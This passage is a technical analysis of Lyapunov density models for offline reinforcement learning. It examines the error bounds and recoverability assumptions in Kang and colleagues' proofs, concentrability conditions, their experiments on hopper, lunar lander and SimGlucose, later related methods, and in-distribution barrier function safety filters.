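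The factor γ, at most 1, is a discount that the exact backup lacks. When γ is below 1, each discounted update, if computed exactly, multiplies the largest difference between any two functions by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same function from any starting point, whereas the undiscounted backup has many fixed points. Kang and colleagues also describe the discount as a way to reduce variance or to allow for greater uncertainty about the distant future.

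The planner uses a dynamics model fitted separately to the same data, and requires G(s_t, a_t) ≤ −log c at every planned step.

### Underestimates and the conservative penalty

Minimising over actions favours those whose values the critic underestimates. Suppose a state has 1,000 unfamiliar actions with a true value of 5, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates is then about 1.8 on average, low enough to pass the threshold of 2.30 for c = 0.1. The actor learns to choose that action, and the backup spreads its low value to the state-action pairs that lead to this state. Since the dataset doesn't contain the action, no recorded transition corrects the error directly.

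Algorithm 1 guards against this in two ways. It trains two critics and uses the larger of their values in the target, whereas reinforcement learning for reward normally uses the smaller. It also adds a penalty adapted from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated reward of actions outside the data. For an LDM, the dangerous error is a value that is too low, so the penalty has to raise the estimates instead.

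The formula in the appendix adds −β log Σ exp G(s, a), summed over actions, to the training loss. Reducing this term raises G, but mostly for actions whose value is already high. If two actions have values 1 and 5, the term pushes the second value up e⁴, or about 55, times as strongly as the first. To mirror CQL, the term would have to be β log Σ exp(−G(s, a)), which mostly raises the lowest value, where an underestimate does the most harm. The code may differ from the formula.

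If the learned function were never below the true LDM, every pair it accepted would belong to the invariant set, and the only drawback would be a smaller set of permitted actions. The penalty encourages this but does not ensure it, and the error bounds of Kang and colleagues do not cover the penalty. The bounds assume that each round of training is a least-squares fit to an exactly computed backup.

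### The average error after repeated updates

Proposition 8.2 compares the learned function with an ideal one. The ideal is the discounted LDM that exact updates would reach with the learned density model E:

Ĝ*(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗE(s_t, a_t) ].

Write Ĝ_K for the learned function after K updates from Ĝ₀ = E, and T for the exact discounted backup. The proposition states that

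‖Ĝ_K − Ĝ*‖_P ≤ Rε_ls/(1 − γ) + γᴷ‖E − Ĝ*‖_∞.

- ‖g‖_P is the average of |g(s, a)| over pairs drawn from the data distribution, and ‖g‖_∞ is its largest value anywhere.
- ε_ls is the largest average fitting error of any single update, max over k of ‖Ĝ_{k+1} − TĜ_k‖_P.
- R is the recoverability of the system, the most by which the density can multiply between a pair with positive density and any pair reachable from it: the supremum of P(s_T, a_T)/P(s₀, a₀).

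The last term is the error from stopping after finitely many updates. If E and Ĝ* differ by up to 10, this term falls below 0.1 after 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and after 459 at γ = 0.99. The other term doesn't vanish with more updates, because each one adds a new error of up to ε_ls. Each later backup multiplies that error by γ and moves it to other pairs, which may have more weight in the average. The factor R is meant to account for this change in weight, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ + γ² + … sums the shrinking errors over all updates.

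With γ = 1, this sum diverges. Kang and colleagues therefore give a separate bound for systems that, after K_fin steps, reach states where E and the LDM differ by at most ε_fin. One example is a stable system that settles in a familiar region. The error is then at most RK_finε_ls + ε_fin. The γ = 1 case matters in practice because they used it in two of their three experimental tasks, with γ = 0.9 in the third.

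### From an average error to a minimum density

A controller needs a guarantee about the particular pair it is in. Proposition 8.5 provides one for a probability mass function, meaning a table of probabilities, under the assumption that E is within ε_p of −log P at every pair. If the learned function gives Ĝ(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c, then for every t there is a sequence of later actions with

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ log c − γ⁻ᵗRε_ls e^{ε_p}/(c(1 − γ)) − ε_p,

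once enough updates have made the stopping error negligible. In the undiscounted case the bound is

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ log c − (RK_finε_ls + ε_fin)e^{ε_p}/c − ε_p.

The proof uses the average error to bound the error at a single pair. If the average error is δ, a pair of probability p can have an error of at most δ/p, since a larger error there would push the average above δ. The proof also replaces Ĝ with the larger of Ĝ and E. A pair that passes the threshold must then have E ≤ −log c, and hence a probability of at least c·e^{−ε_p}. The error there is at most δe^{ε_p}/c, so Ĝ* is at most −log c + δe^{ε_p}/c. By the definition of Ĝ*, some future trajectory keeps γᵗE(s_t, a_t) within the same bound, and dividing by γᵗ gives the result.

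Lowering the threshold c thus permits rarer pairs and also magnifies the fitting error by 1/c. With continuous data the conversion fails, because a single point has zero probability and a large error there need not affect the average. Kang and colleagues instead bound only the volume of the region where the density is at least c and the error is large, though their formula omits a factor of 1/c from one term. This bound offers limited protection against a planner that searches for low values, because such a planner favors underestimated regions, however small they are.

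The assumption about the density model is also demanding, because it must hold at every state-action pair, including those with few or no records. The appendix relaxes it by allowing E to be wrong on a fraction δ_p of the state-action space, and concludes that the guarantee then holds with probability 1 − 2δ_p. This would follow if the controller's pairs were drawn uniformly at random from that space. But they result from an optimisation, so they could fall in that fraction far more often than random draws would.

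### What the discount costs

With no errors, the discounted guarantee is P(s_t, a_t) ≥ c^(γ⁻ᵗ). At c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is at least about 0.002 after 100 steps and about 10⁻¹⁵² after 500. The bound at 500 steps is too small to be useful. In a table whose rarest recorded pair has probability 0.01, for example, every recorded pair is far above this bound.

The loss occurs because the discount gives distant dangers less weight. Suppose every route from the current pair reaches a dead end of probability 0.01 after t steps, and everything before it is familiar. The dead end's unfamiliarity is 4.61, which the discount reduces to 4.61γᵗ. With the threshold of 2.30, the pair satisfies the constraint once γᵗ is one half or less.

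| γ | Fitting error multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) | Dead end accepted from | Assured probability after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 steps ahead | 10⁻³⁷⁶⁴⁹ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 steps ahead | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 steps ahead | 0.08 |

A discount close to 1 sees further but lets fitting errors accumulate for longer.

Densities above 1 cause another problem because their unfamiliarity is negative, and multiplying a negative number by γ moves it towards zero. If a system can stay at a pair with E = −5, the updates at γ = 0.99 raise its value to −4.95, to −1.83 after 100 updates, and eventually to 0. Ĝ* is never negative when E is bounded, because γᵗE(s_t, a_t) tends to zero along any trajectory. If the density exceeds 1 everywhere, every value therefore converges to 0. A threshold above 1 then excludes every pair, and a threshold of 1 accepts every pair, whether its density is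 2 or 2,000.

Changing units so that all densities are below 1 avoids negative values, but with a discount the choice of units affects which actions pass, even if c is rescaled to match. For example, with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a dead end of density 0.01 one step ahead has a discounted value of 4.14. This is above the threshold of 2.30, so the constraint rejects it. Measuring six position coordinates in centimetres instead of metres divides all densities by 10¹², which adds 27.6 to every value of E and, after rescaling c, to the threshold. The discounted value is then 0.9 × 32.2 = 29.0, which is below the new threshold of 29.9, so the dead end passes.

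### A good sequence exists, but the controller may not find it

With an exact LDM, the next state always has an allowed action, but with a learned one it may not. Even the ideal discounted function guarantees only that the best value at the next state is at most G(s, a)/γ, which can be above the threshold.

In the dead-end example at γ = 0.9, the value seven steps away is 2.20 and the action satisfies the constraint. One step later the best value is 2.45, and no action satisfies it. Even without discounting, fitting errors can also leave the controller in a state with no allowed action, if the critic underestimates the value of the current action or overestimates the values of all actions at the next state.

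Proposition 8.5 still holds in that situation as far as its premises do. Because the previous action passed, some sequence of actions keeps the density above the stated bound, but the proposition does not identify that sequence. Kang and colleagues note that replanning renews the guarantee each time the controller commits to an action, but this works only while the controller can find an action that passes. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy, and the proposition gives no bound on how well that policy does. The proposition also assumes exact minimisation over actions during training, whereas Algorithm 1 uses the actor for this minimisation.

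For comparison, the appendix derives a bound for a planner with a density constraint. It assumes that the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f, that E has Lipschitz constant L_P, and that the model's error at a pair is at most ε_f/P(s, a). Following the plan for t steps, up to the horizon H, then costs at most

L_Pε_f(1 + L_f + … + L_f^{t−1})e^{ε_p}/c + ε_p

in log density. For a system that doubles differences at each step, such as s' = 2s + a, the sum is 1,023 after ten steps. With L_P = 1, ε_f = 0.001, c = 0.1 and an exact density model, the cost is 10.2. Beyond H there is no bound at all. The LDM bound continues past the horizon and needs no Lipschitz constant, but it depends on R instead.

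Kang and colleagues also derive a corollary meant to limit how far the planner's predicted return can differ from the real one. It assumes that the error in the predicted reward at a state-action pair (s, a) is at most ε_r/√P(s, a). As printed, the corollary can't be right for accurate models. With γ = 0.99, 100 steps, ε_r = 0.01, c = 0.5 and no other errors, its conditions hold, but it gives an upper limit of about −451 on an absolute difference, which can't be negative. The proof uses the inequality 1/√x ≤ 1 − log x, which fails for x above 1, and x exceeds 1 wherever the reward error is small. If the density stays at c or above, a direct calculation limits the reward error at each step to ε_r/√c = 0.014 and the discounted total over 100 steps to about 0.9.

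### How small the fitting error must be

Take the undiscounted bound with R = 10, K_fin = 100, an average fitting error of 0.001 and c = 0.01, and set the other errors to zero. The slack is

10 × 100 × 0.001/0.01 = 100 nats,

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.7 in probability. The assured probability falls from 0.01 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. To bring the slack down to one nat, the average error would have to be 0.00001.

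The paper's appendix includes a standard result on how much data this takes. For a finite class 𝒢 of candidate functions and a dataset of n transitions, with probability 1 − δ,

ε_ls ≤ 12E_max √(ln(|𝒢|²K/δ)/n) + 3√ε_aprx,

where E_max is the highest unfamiliarity in the data and ε_aprx measures how badly the class can represent the result of a backup. Suppose that E_max is 10, that the class has only 500 functions and represents every backup perfectly, and that K = 100 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 0.18 for 8.5 million transitions, the size of the largest dataset in the experiments. It reaches 0.001 at about 290 billion transitions.

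These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller. A learned LDM could therefore work well even where the propositions guarantee almost nothing, but only experiments could show that it does.

### The direction of the recoverability ratio

The definition of R does not appear to match its use in the proof. Kang and colleagues define it as the largest ratio of later density to initial density, P(s_T, a_T)/P(s₀, a₀). In the proof, an average over starting pairs has to be replaced with an average over the pairs reached t steps later:

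Σ |error at (s_t, a_t)| P(s₀, a₀) ≤ R Σ |error at (s_t, a_t)| P(s_t, a_t).

This requires P(s₀, a₀) ≤ R·P(s_t, a_t), which limits the ratio of initial to later density. Several starting pairs can also lead to the same later pair, so their probabilities have to be added. The paper does not discuss the mismatch, and this argument is inferred from its proof, not taken from a published correction. The proceedings page for Kang and colleagues' paper lists no erratum. Their wording supports the reversed ratio, since they describe a one-step version of R as measuring how much the density can decrease, although the formula measures an increase.

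A small example shows that the difference matters. State x has one action, which leads to state y, and y has one action, which stays at y. The data contain the state-action pair at x with probability 0.99 and the pair at y with probability 0.01, as if most recordings stopped after one step. The density can never increase, so R = 1. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that the density model is exact and that each fit is exact at x but underestimates the value at y by 3. The average fitting error is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so Proposition 8.2 gives a limit of 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 after many updates.

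The learned value at y is 4.61 − 3 = 1.61, so the backup gives 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.44 at x, where the ideal value is 4.14. Since nearly all the data are at x, the average error is 2.7, nine times the stated limit. Proposition 8.5 also fails. At c = 0.2, the learned value at x is below the threshold of 1.61, so the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.032 one step later, but the only possible next pair has probability 0.01.

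The proof works if a different constant replaces R. Start from pairs drawn from P, follow a policy π for t steps, and let P_t^π be the resulting distribution. The constant C must satisfy

P_t^π(s, a) ≤ C·P(s, a) for every t, every pair (s, a) and every policy π that the proof uses.

This is a concentrability condition, a bound on how much more often a policy visits a pair than the data distribution does. In the example, all the probability is at y after one step, so C = 1/0.01 = 100. The corrected limit on the average error is 30, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

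### What the needed condition implies about coverage

If the condition held for every policy, it would guarantee almost everything that the LDM is meant to provide. For any state-action pair with probability p and any sequence of later actions, a policy that follows the sequence has a distribution P_t^π that puts at least probability p on the pair reached after t steps, so P(s_t, a_t) ≥ p/C. No controller that starts at a pair with probability c could then reach a pair with probability below c/C. With C = 10 and c = 0.01, the loss is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. For the same values and K_fin = 100, the learned LDM's guarantee loses 100 nats unless the fitting error is below 0.001, and it would improve on the c/C bound only at an error below about 0.00002.

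Data also cannot have coverage this broad in the situations where an LDM is most useful. C is infinite if any recorded transition ends in a state with no records. This happens in the integer example of Kang and colleagues, where the data include an action that takes the system from state 2 to state 7, which has no records. They nevertheless use R to argue that a learned LDM avoids the trap in this example. With a two-step horizon and 100 actions at state 2, the printed definition gives R = 100. Their condition then requires an average fitting error below about 0.0004, even if the density model is exact.

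The obvious reply is that the condition need hold only for the policies that the proof uses, which are far fewer than all policies. Errors spread through minimisation over actions. Suppose the learned function is too low at some pair because it is too low at the next state s', and let â be the action that minimises Ĝ there. Then

min over a' of Ĝ*(s', a') − min over a' of Ĝ(s', a') ≤ Ĝ*(s', â) − Ĝ(s', â).

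An underestimate therefore spreads only along actions that are best under the learned function, while an overestimate spreads along actions that are best under the ideal function. The data do not have to cover the actions an arbitrary policy would take.

This weakens the requirement considerably. If the learned minimisers stay among common pairs, C can be modest even when other policies could drive the system anywhere, and the LDM's guarantee is then not redundant. But nobody knows these policies before training. They tend to choose actions outside the data whose values are underestimated, and C becomes infinite if they do. The conservative penalty corrects individual values, and by keeping the learned minimisers near the data it also helps keep C finite. The restriction does not help in the two-state example, where each state has only one action and C is still 100.

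### Concentrability in current offline theory

Research on learning to maximize reward has studied the same condition for two decades. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the standard all-policy version, in which every distribution that some policy can reach must have a ratio to the data distribution below C. The paper criticizes this condition for requiring the data to cover bad policies too. If a dataset contains many examples of a good option and very few of a bad one, the good option is easy to find, but C is large because some policy would choose the bad one.

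C can be large even in simple systems. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes a chain of states in which one action returns to the first state and the other advances by one. If the behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability, the tenth state and the advancing action occur together about once every 2,048 steps in a long record. A policy that always advances is certain to reach that pair nine steps after the first state, so C is at least 2,048.

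Better data can't always keep C small. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs deterministic systems for which C grows exponentially with the horizon under every data distribution. In a binary tree of depth 20, for example, a policy can reach any of about a million leaves with certainty, but no distribution can give all of them a probability above one in a million. A bound on C therefore restricts the dynamics as well as the dataset. One common version of the coefficient becomes smaller as the dynamics become noisier, as *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) observes, so the deterministic systems for which the LDM is defined are the least favourable case.

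Recent theory often asks for less. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses single-policy concentrability,

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a)/d^b(s, a),

where d* and d^b are the distributions of pairs under the optimal policy and in the data. The data then have to cover only what the optimal policy does. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this substantially weaker than coverage of all policies, and describes a clipped version of C* that can be as low as one divided by the number of states. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a Bayesian coefficient that averages over the models that are plausible given the data. It never exceeds the corresponding worst-case coefficient.

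The current LDM proof needs more than single-policy coverage. Methods that rely on single-policy coverage are usually pessimistic, meaning they are designed to undervalue what the data do not support. The LDM proof instead resembles the analysis of fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to its own backup without pessimism. Bounds for such methods still depend on broader coverage, and those in *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) grow polynomially with the coefficient. If the LDM had a sufficiently strong penalty, its proof might need coverage only of a policy that keeps the density high. The penalty would rule out underestimates by construction, and poor coverage would only shrink the certified set.

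*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives the first analysis beyond finite tables of CQL, the method that the LDM penalty imitates. It also proves that single-policy coverage can be insufficient even when the learner's function class contains the optimal value function and the result of every backup. In the paper's example, the coverage coefficient is at most 2 and the class has only four functions. The learner must choose between two routes, one of which leads to a recorded action that earns the full reward. On the other, only an unrecorded action earns it, and the learner can't tell which action that is. Both routes have the same optimal value from the second step on, so value estimates don't reveal which one is safe to take. The number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of states,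 unless the routes' first rewards differ enough to be detected with fewer samples.

An LDM would partly avoid this difficulty because it assigns a high value to an unrecorded action regardless of the reward. But the analysis of CQL concerns sums of rewards and needs further conditions, and it doesn't directly apply to a backup that takes a maximum.

### Continuous states and actions

The condition fails more basically in continuous systems. After one step, a deterministic policy puts all its probability on pairs (s, π(s)), which form a surface of zero volume in the space of states and actions. A data distribution with a density gives that surface probability zero, so C is infinite however thoroughly the data cover the space. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) proves this for fitted Q-iteration when no single action has positive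 probability under the data, as with Gaussian exploration noise. The corrected version of Proposition 8.2 therefore gives no finite bound for a deterministic minimiser with continuous actions, and the same objection applies to a policy that maximises over continuous actions.

A finite ratio is harder to guarantee when the dynamics are deterministic. According to *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026), a finite ratio in continuous spaces traditionally requires the transitions to have a probability density, so that the distribution of visited states does not collapse onto isolated points or surfaces. Deterministic transitions do not have such a density. The paper limits the comparison with the data to the sets where its candidate solutions violate their constraints. A similar approach for LDMs would compare the distributions only where the learned value is too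 low.

Haußmann and colleagues instead average the policy's action over a small window of radius σ. If the density of a one-dimensional action is at least c, the ratio becomes at most 1/(2σc), so that c = 0.1 and σ = 0.05 give 100. The price is an error of up to Lσ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the fitting error. Under deterministic dynamics they have to smooth the state too. For data whose states come from a spread-out distribution, as when a simulator restarts at random, the expected loss then falls as

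N^(−1/(d_S + d_A + 2)),

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of transitions and d_S and d_A are the numbers of state and action variables. They also prove that no learner can improve the exponent with data of this kind.

At this rate, halving the error in a problem with two state variables and one action variable takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data. The largest task on which Kang and colleagues test the LDM has 12 state variables and three action variables, so halving the error there takes 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much. The result concerns rewards, and none of the work described here extends it to the LDM backup. Its smoothness assumption may also fit LDMs poorly, because an LDM can change abruptly at the edge of an invariant set.

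A user can't reliably measure the coefficient from data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that C* depends on the unknown optimal policy, so it can't be computed exactly from data and practitioners have to use substitutes such as estimated density ratios. For an LDM, the relevant policies are available after training, but estimating how often they visit rare pairs requires a model that is accurate at those pairs, where the dataset has the fewest records.

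## Experiments with Lyapunov density models

The error bounds promise little at realistic data sizes, so the case for a learned LDM depends on how well it works in practice. Kang and colleagues tested it on three simulated control tasks. In each task they trained every component on the same fixed dataset and planned with a learned dynamics model under one of four constraints:

- an LDM trained with Algorithm 1;
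- a density model, used as a density constraint;
- an ensemble of five separately trained dynamics models, which accepts an action if the variance of their predictions is low enough;
- no constraint.

Predictions from separately trained models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their variance is another measure of unfamiliarity. Like the density model, the ensemble scores each step without accounting for what happens afterward.

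### The three tasks

| | Hopper | Lunar lander | SimGlucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | move a one-legged robot to a target position | land on a target pad | keep a patient's blood glucose near 140 |
| State variables | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Action variables | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded transitions | 8,499,511 | 1,650,022 | 1 million |
| Source of the data | expert policies with added noise | expert policies with added noise | a standard feedback controller |
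| Tests of each method | 10 for each of 5 targets | 10 for each of 2 pads | 100 |
| Actions sampled per decision | 1,024 | 8,000 | 1,024 |

Kang and colleagues used five random seeds per task. In the hopper data, the experts hop forwards, hop backwards or stop, depending on their targets, so a controller that merely copied recorded actions would not reach a new target. In SimGlucose, the recorded controller already had the same target as the planner, 140, so a good copy of it would have been a serious competitor. The comparison includes no such copy and no conventional offline reinforcement learning algorithm, so it ranks only constraints on a planner.

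The appendix also mentions a ventilator task and refers to four domains, but the paper gives results for only three.

### The ranking and the threshold

In every task, the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded, the density model and the ensemble did better, and the LDM did best. The paper plots medians and quartiles over the seeds but does not state the rewards or failure rates in the text or a table, so the ranking is easier to cite than the size of the gap.

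To put the three constraints on a common scale, Kang and colleagues express each threshold as the percentage of recorded pairs that fail it. At 0, every pair passes; at 50, the less familiar half fails; at 100, essentially none pass. They show one LDM-constrained hopper run at each of these settings. The robot falls over at 0, hops to the target at 50, and stands still at 100. Reward is thus highest at intermediate thresholds, while failures are common at loose thresholds and rare at strict ones.

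An exact LDM would produce this pattern if some of the recorded runs ended in a fall. A state-action pair that makes a fall unavoidable has the same value as the fall. If such pairs make up 5% of the dataset, the LDM starts to exclude them only when the threshold passes 5%. A density model has no such cut-off, because these pairs can have high density.

The paper compares the methods in two ways, first with each at its best threshold and then by summing each method's average reward over a range of thresholds. Using the best threshold helps all three constraints equally, but the first comparison is a poor guide to offline use because finding that threshold takes trials on the real system, which an offline learner doesn't have. The sum is more relevant because a method scores well only if it still performs well when the threshold is poorly chosen.

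On the percentage scale, changing the units doesn't affect which pairs the LDM accepts, except possibly in SimGlucose, where the LDM used a discount.

### One step of planning

In all three tasks the planner looked only one step ahead. It sampled random actions, predicted the result of each and executed the best one that passed the constraint. This favours the LDM, because a density constraint is weakest with a horizon of one, where it checks only the current state-action pair and not the next state. Kang and colleagues did not test a density constraint over the 10 or 20 steps typical of learned planners. A longer horizon might have narrowed the gap, although acceptable sequences of 10 actions are much harder to find by random sampling than acceptable single actions.

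The short horizon also makes it hard to tell why the unconstrained planner failed. Kang and colleagues blame model exploitation, but the rewards could also explain the failure. In the lunar lander task, the reward is minus the distance to the pad, with no penalty for speed. Even with a perfect model, a planner that looks one step ahead would head for the pad as fast as possible and probably crash. Likewise, the hopper's reward depends only on its distance from the target, so the planner gains nothing by keeping it upright if leaning forward brings it a few centimetres closer.

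An LDM can correct such short-sightedness even when the model's predictions are exact, because it contains information about the distant future. The experiments may therefore show that adding this long-term information helps a short-sighted planner, which is useful but different from protecting against model error. Running the same planner with the simulator as its model would have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

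### Failure as a substitute for leaving the data

The theorem concerns the density P(s, a) along the trajectory, but the experiments measure reward and failure. A run fails when it ends early, for example because the hopper falls or the patient's glucose becomes dangerously high or low. Kang and colleagues explain that there is no clear objective way to measure whether a trajectory is in-distribution, and that failure is a reasonable substitute because the data are concentrated in states where the run has not failed.

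The substitute can be wrong in both directions. A hopper balancing in a posture that no expert adopted is outside the data but has not failed, and some failures are inside the data because the hopper and lunar lander datasets contain early terminations. The density model's score at each step of every run was available as a more direct measure. That score would also have been biased, because a controller that seeks low values of E can exploit errors in the density model, but it would have measured the quantity in the guarantee.

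A choice in the training data makes the failure rate, otherwise a neutral measure, favour the LDM. For hopper and lunar lander, Kang and colleagues manually labelled the points of early termination as having low density. The LDM backup spreads that label to every state-action pair from which termination is unavoidable, however common the pair is in the data. The LDM thus learned to avoid the events that the failure rate counts. According to the appendix, these labels were for LDM training, while the density constraint used the unmodified density model.

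(The printed formula for the label is the lowest score in the dataset minus three standard deviations. This gives a low density only if the scores are log densities, so the sign must be the reverse of that of E in the rest of the paper.)

Liu, Yang and Li (2024), in *CDSA*, object that the labels bring subjective human knowledge into the method and make it less general. The labels do have some basis in the theory. When a run ends in a fall, the data contain no action for the state after it, so an exact LDM would give the final state-action pair an infinite value, and a finite label is a milder version of this. But a recording that stops because time is up has no next action either, so someone has to decide which endings count as dead ends. A fair test would have been to give the density model the same labels or to train the LDM without them.

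SimGlucose used no such labels, so they can't explain the LDM's advantage there. SimGlucose is also the smallest task, with two state variables, and the only one in which the LDM used a discount.

### When no sampled action passes

Each of the three constraints had its own backup policy for such steps, trained to choose the most acceptable action under that constraint. Only the LDM's backup policy takes later states into account, and that difference is part of what the experiment was meant to compare. Training was unequal for the hopper, where the LDM's policy had 3 million steps and the other two had 500,000, though the LDM had to learn its value function in the same steps.

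The paper doesn't report how often the backup policies acted, but at strict thresholds it may have been most of the time. At a threshold of 100, an action passes only if it scores better than anything in the dataset, so the backup policy probably controls the hopper that stands still throughout. Standing still is a familiar behaviour that can continue indefinitely, so minimising G would favour it. If the backup policy was in control, the results at strict thresholds provide little evidence about planning under an LDM constraint.

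Kang claims that a learned LDM improves on single-step density models in several domains. The experiments support this for planners with a one-step horizon, most clearly in SimGlucose. They don't show that the controller stayed above any density level, or that an LDM beats a density constraint applied over a longer plan.

### The discount

Kang and colleagues also trained LDMs on the lunar lander task with discounts of γ = 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, using three seeds each, and compared them with the density model. The paper plots reward and failure rate but doesn't describe the results in words.

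The backup formula predicts what the discount should do. At γ = 0 the target is max{E, 0}, which is the density model's own score wherever E is positive. Lowering γ from 1 therefore moves the LDM gradually towards the density model:

| γ | Weight of a danger 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |

If the LDM does better because of its foresight, performance should fall in the same order, unless the discount also makes training more stable. The paper doesn't explain why it uses a discount of 0.9 for SimGlucose or compare discounts in that task, so it is unclear how much of the LDM's advantage there came from looking far ahead.

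### Later tests

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the 2022 experiments, and few later papers have tested anything like an LDM. CDSA, the method of Liu and colleagues, has a similar aim but works by adding two corrections to the action of an already trained policy, one towards actions that are more common in the data and one towards nearby states that are more common. The paper reports improvements of 12.7% and 5.2% for two offline algorithms on a standard benchmark. These improvements are relative to the same algorithms without the corrections, not to an LDM.

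Liu and colleagues also argue that the LDM approach offers no guidance once the system is outside the data. This fits the earlier example, where a policy that minimises G may stay in a rare state forever. They add that errors accumulate when the dynamics model is used repeatedly. That is true of long plans, but it hardly applies to the experiments of Kang and colleagues, whose planner predicted one step and then observed the real state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CDSA has the opposite limitation, because a correction quickly raises the density of the current pair without accounting for what comes later.

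The closest later test is by Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*. They start from a Decision Transformer, a neural network that generates actions by continuing a sequence of states and actions. Before a run, the network generates several trajectories from the starting state. The method finds the least familiar step in each trajectory and selects the trajectory where that step is most familiar. The formula for the maximal LDM applies the same criterion, but to all infinite trajectories rather than a few finite ones. A few steps from the selected trajectory become a prompt. The network continues this prompt to generate new trajectories, and a second selection among them yields the final prompt.

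On 12 navigation tasks with hazards, this lowered the cost of unsafe behaviour in 11. An average cost of 1 is the most that the benchmark counts as safe. Averaging the published costs over the 12 tasks gives:

| Prompt | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| A random imagined trajectory | 1.13 |
| The trajectory with the most unfamiliar step | 1.17 |
| Selection by Han and colleagues | 1.03 |

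More than half of the improvement thus comes from having a prompt at all, and even the least familiar trajectory is better than none. Selecting the prompt also helps, since the selected prompt had a lower cost than the random one in 11 of the 12 tasks. But the share of runs with at least one safety violation fell only from 89% without a prompt to 87% with the selected one. The effect on early terminations varied across simulated walking robots. They fell from 20% to 10% for a humanoid with expert data, but stayed at 100% for a hopper with medium-quality data.

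The function that Han and colleagues use is not an LDM in the original sense. They replace the data density with an estimate of how often the trained policy visits each pair, and they subtract the current unfamiliarity:

G_SAS(s, a) = min over policies of [ max over t of E(s_t, a_t) ] − E(s, a).

After the subtraction, a low value no longer implies a high density. In the three-state example, staying at s1 has an unfamiliarity of 4.61 and no later pair is less familiar, so G_SAS is 4.61 − 4.61 = 0. The least familiar pair in the system thus gets the value the method assigns to an equilibrium.

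The second selection counts the steps at which G_SAS does not rise. In Han and colleagues' proof of their guarantee, the first term of G_SAS is the same at every step of a trajectory, so G_SAS falls exactly when unfamiliarity rises. As printed, the rule would therefore prefer trajectories that become less familiar. But adding this selection lowered the cost in all three tasks where they tested it separately, so their code may not follow the formula. They did not run the original LDM for comparison, so the 2022 ranking has no outside check.

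## Safety filters that treat unfamiliar states as forbidden

An LDM constrains a planner's search, while a safety filter can be added to any controller, even a human operator. The filter replaces a proposed action only when that action would take the system out of an allowed set. To keep the system near the data, a designer declares unfamiliar states forbidden and uses as the allowed set all states from which the system can still avoid them.

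In the system s' = 2s + a, with actions between −1 and 1 and data covering states between −2 and 2, the forbidden states are those with |s| > 2. The system can avoid them forever only from states with |s| ≤ 1, so the filter accepts an action if |2s + a| ≤ 1. At s = 0.8, it accepts actions from −1 to −0.6. It replaces a = 0, which would lead to 1.6, a state within the data from which every action leads outside it. A filter based on a barrier function substitutes the closest acceptable action, −0.6. One based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability typically switches to the safest action, −1.

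### In-distribution barrier functions

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train such a filter on camera images, using only recordings of safe behaviour. No recording may contain a state from which failure is unavoidable, even if the failure comes later. One network compresses each image into a short vector, the latent state x. Another predicts the rate of change of x as f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action.

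The in-distribution barrier function (iDBF) B should be positive at familiar latent states and negative elsewhere. Since the recordings contain no examples of "elsewhere", Castañeda and colleagues generate them:

1. They fit a model of the behaviour policy, which gives the density of each action in each state.
2. At recorded states, they draw random actions and keep those with a density below a threshold p.
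3. The dynamics model predicts where these rare actions lead after one time step, and the training treats the results as unfamiliar.

With [y]⁺ = max(0, y) and small positive margins ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, the training loss is a weighted sum of three averages:

- [ε₁ − B(x)]⁺ over recorded states;
- [ε₂ + B(x)]⁺ over generated states;
- [ε₃ − dB/dt − α(B(x))]⁺ over recorded state-action pairs.

The last term encourages the barrier condition, dB/dt ≥ −α(B). This term covers every recorded action, so B should permit all of them and the filter should not be stricter than necessary. At run time, the filter executes whichever action satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposed one. Because the condition is linear in u, finding this action takes only a few milliseconds.

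The generated labels can be wrong, because a rare action may lead to a familiar state. One example is the system s' = 2s + a with no limit on the action, where the recorded states are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the recorded actions are scattered around −2s with a standard deviation of 0.5. At s = 0.5 the typical action is −1, so a = 0.2 is rare. It leads to 1.2, which the data cover as well as any other state in that range. The loss then pushes B up at 1.2 because the state is recorded and down because a rare action leads there.

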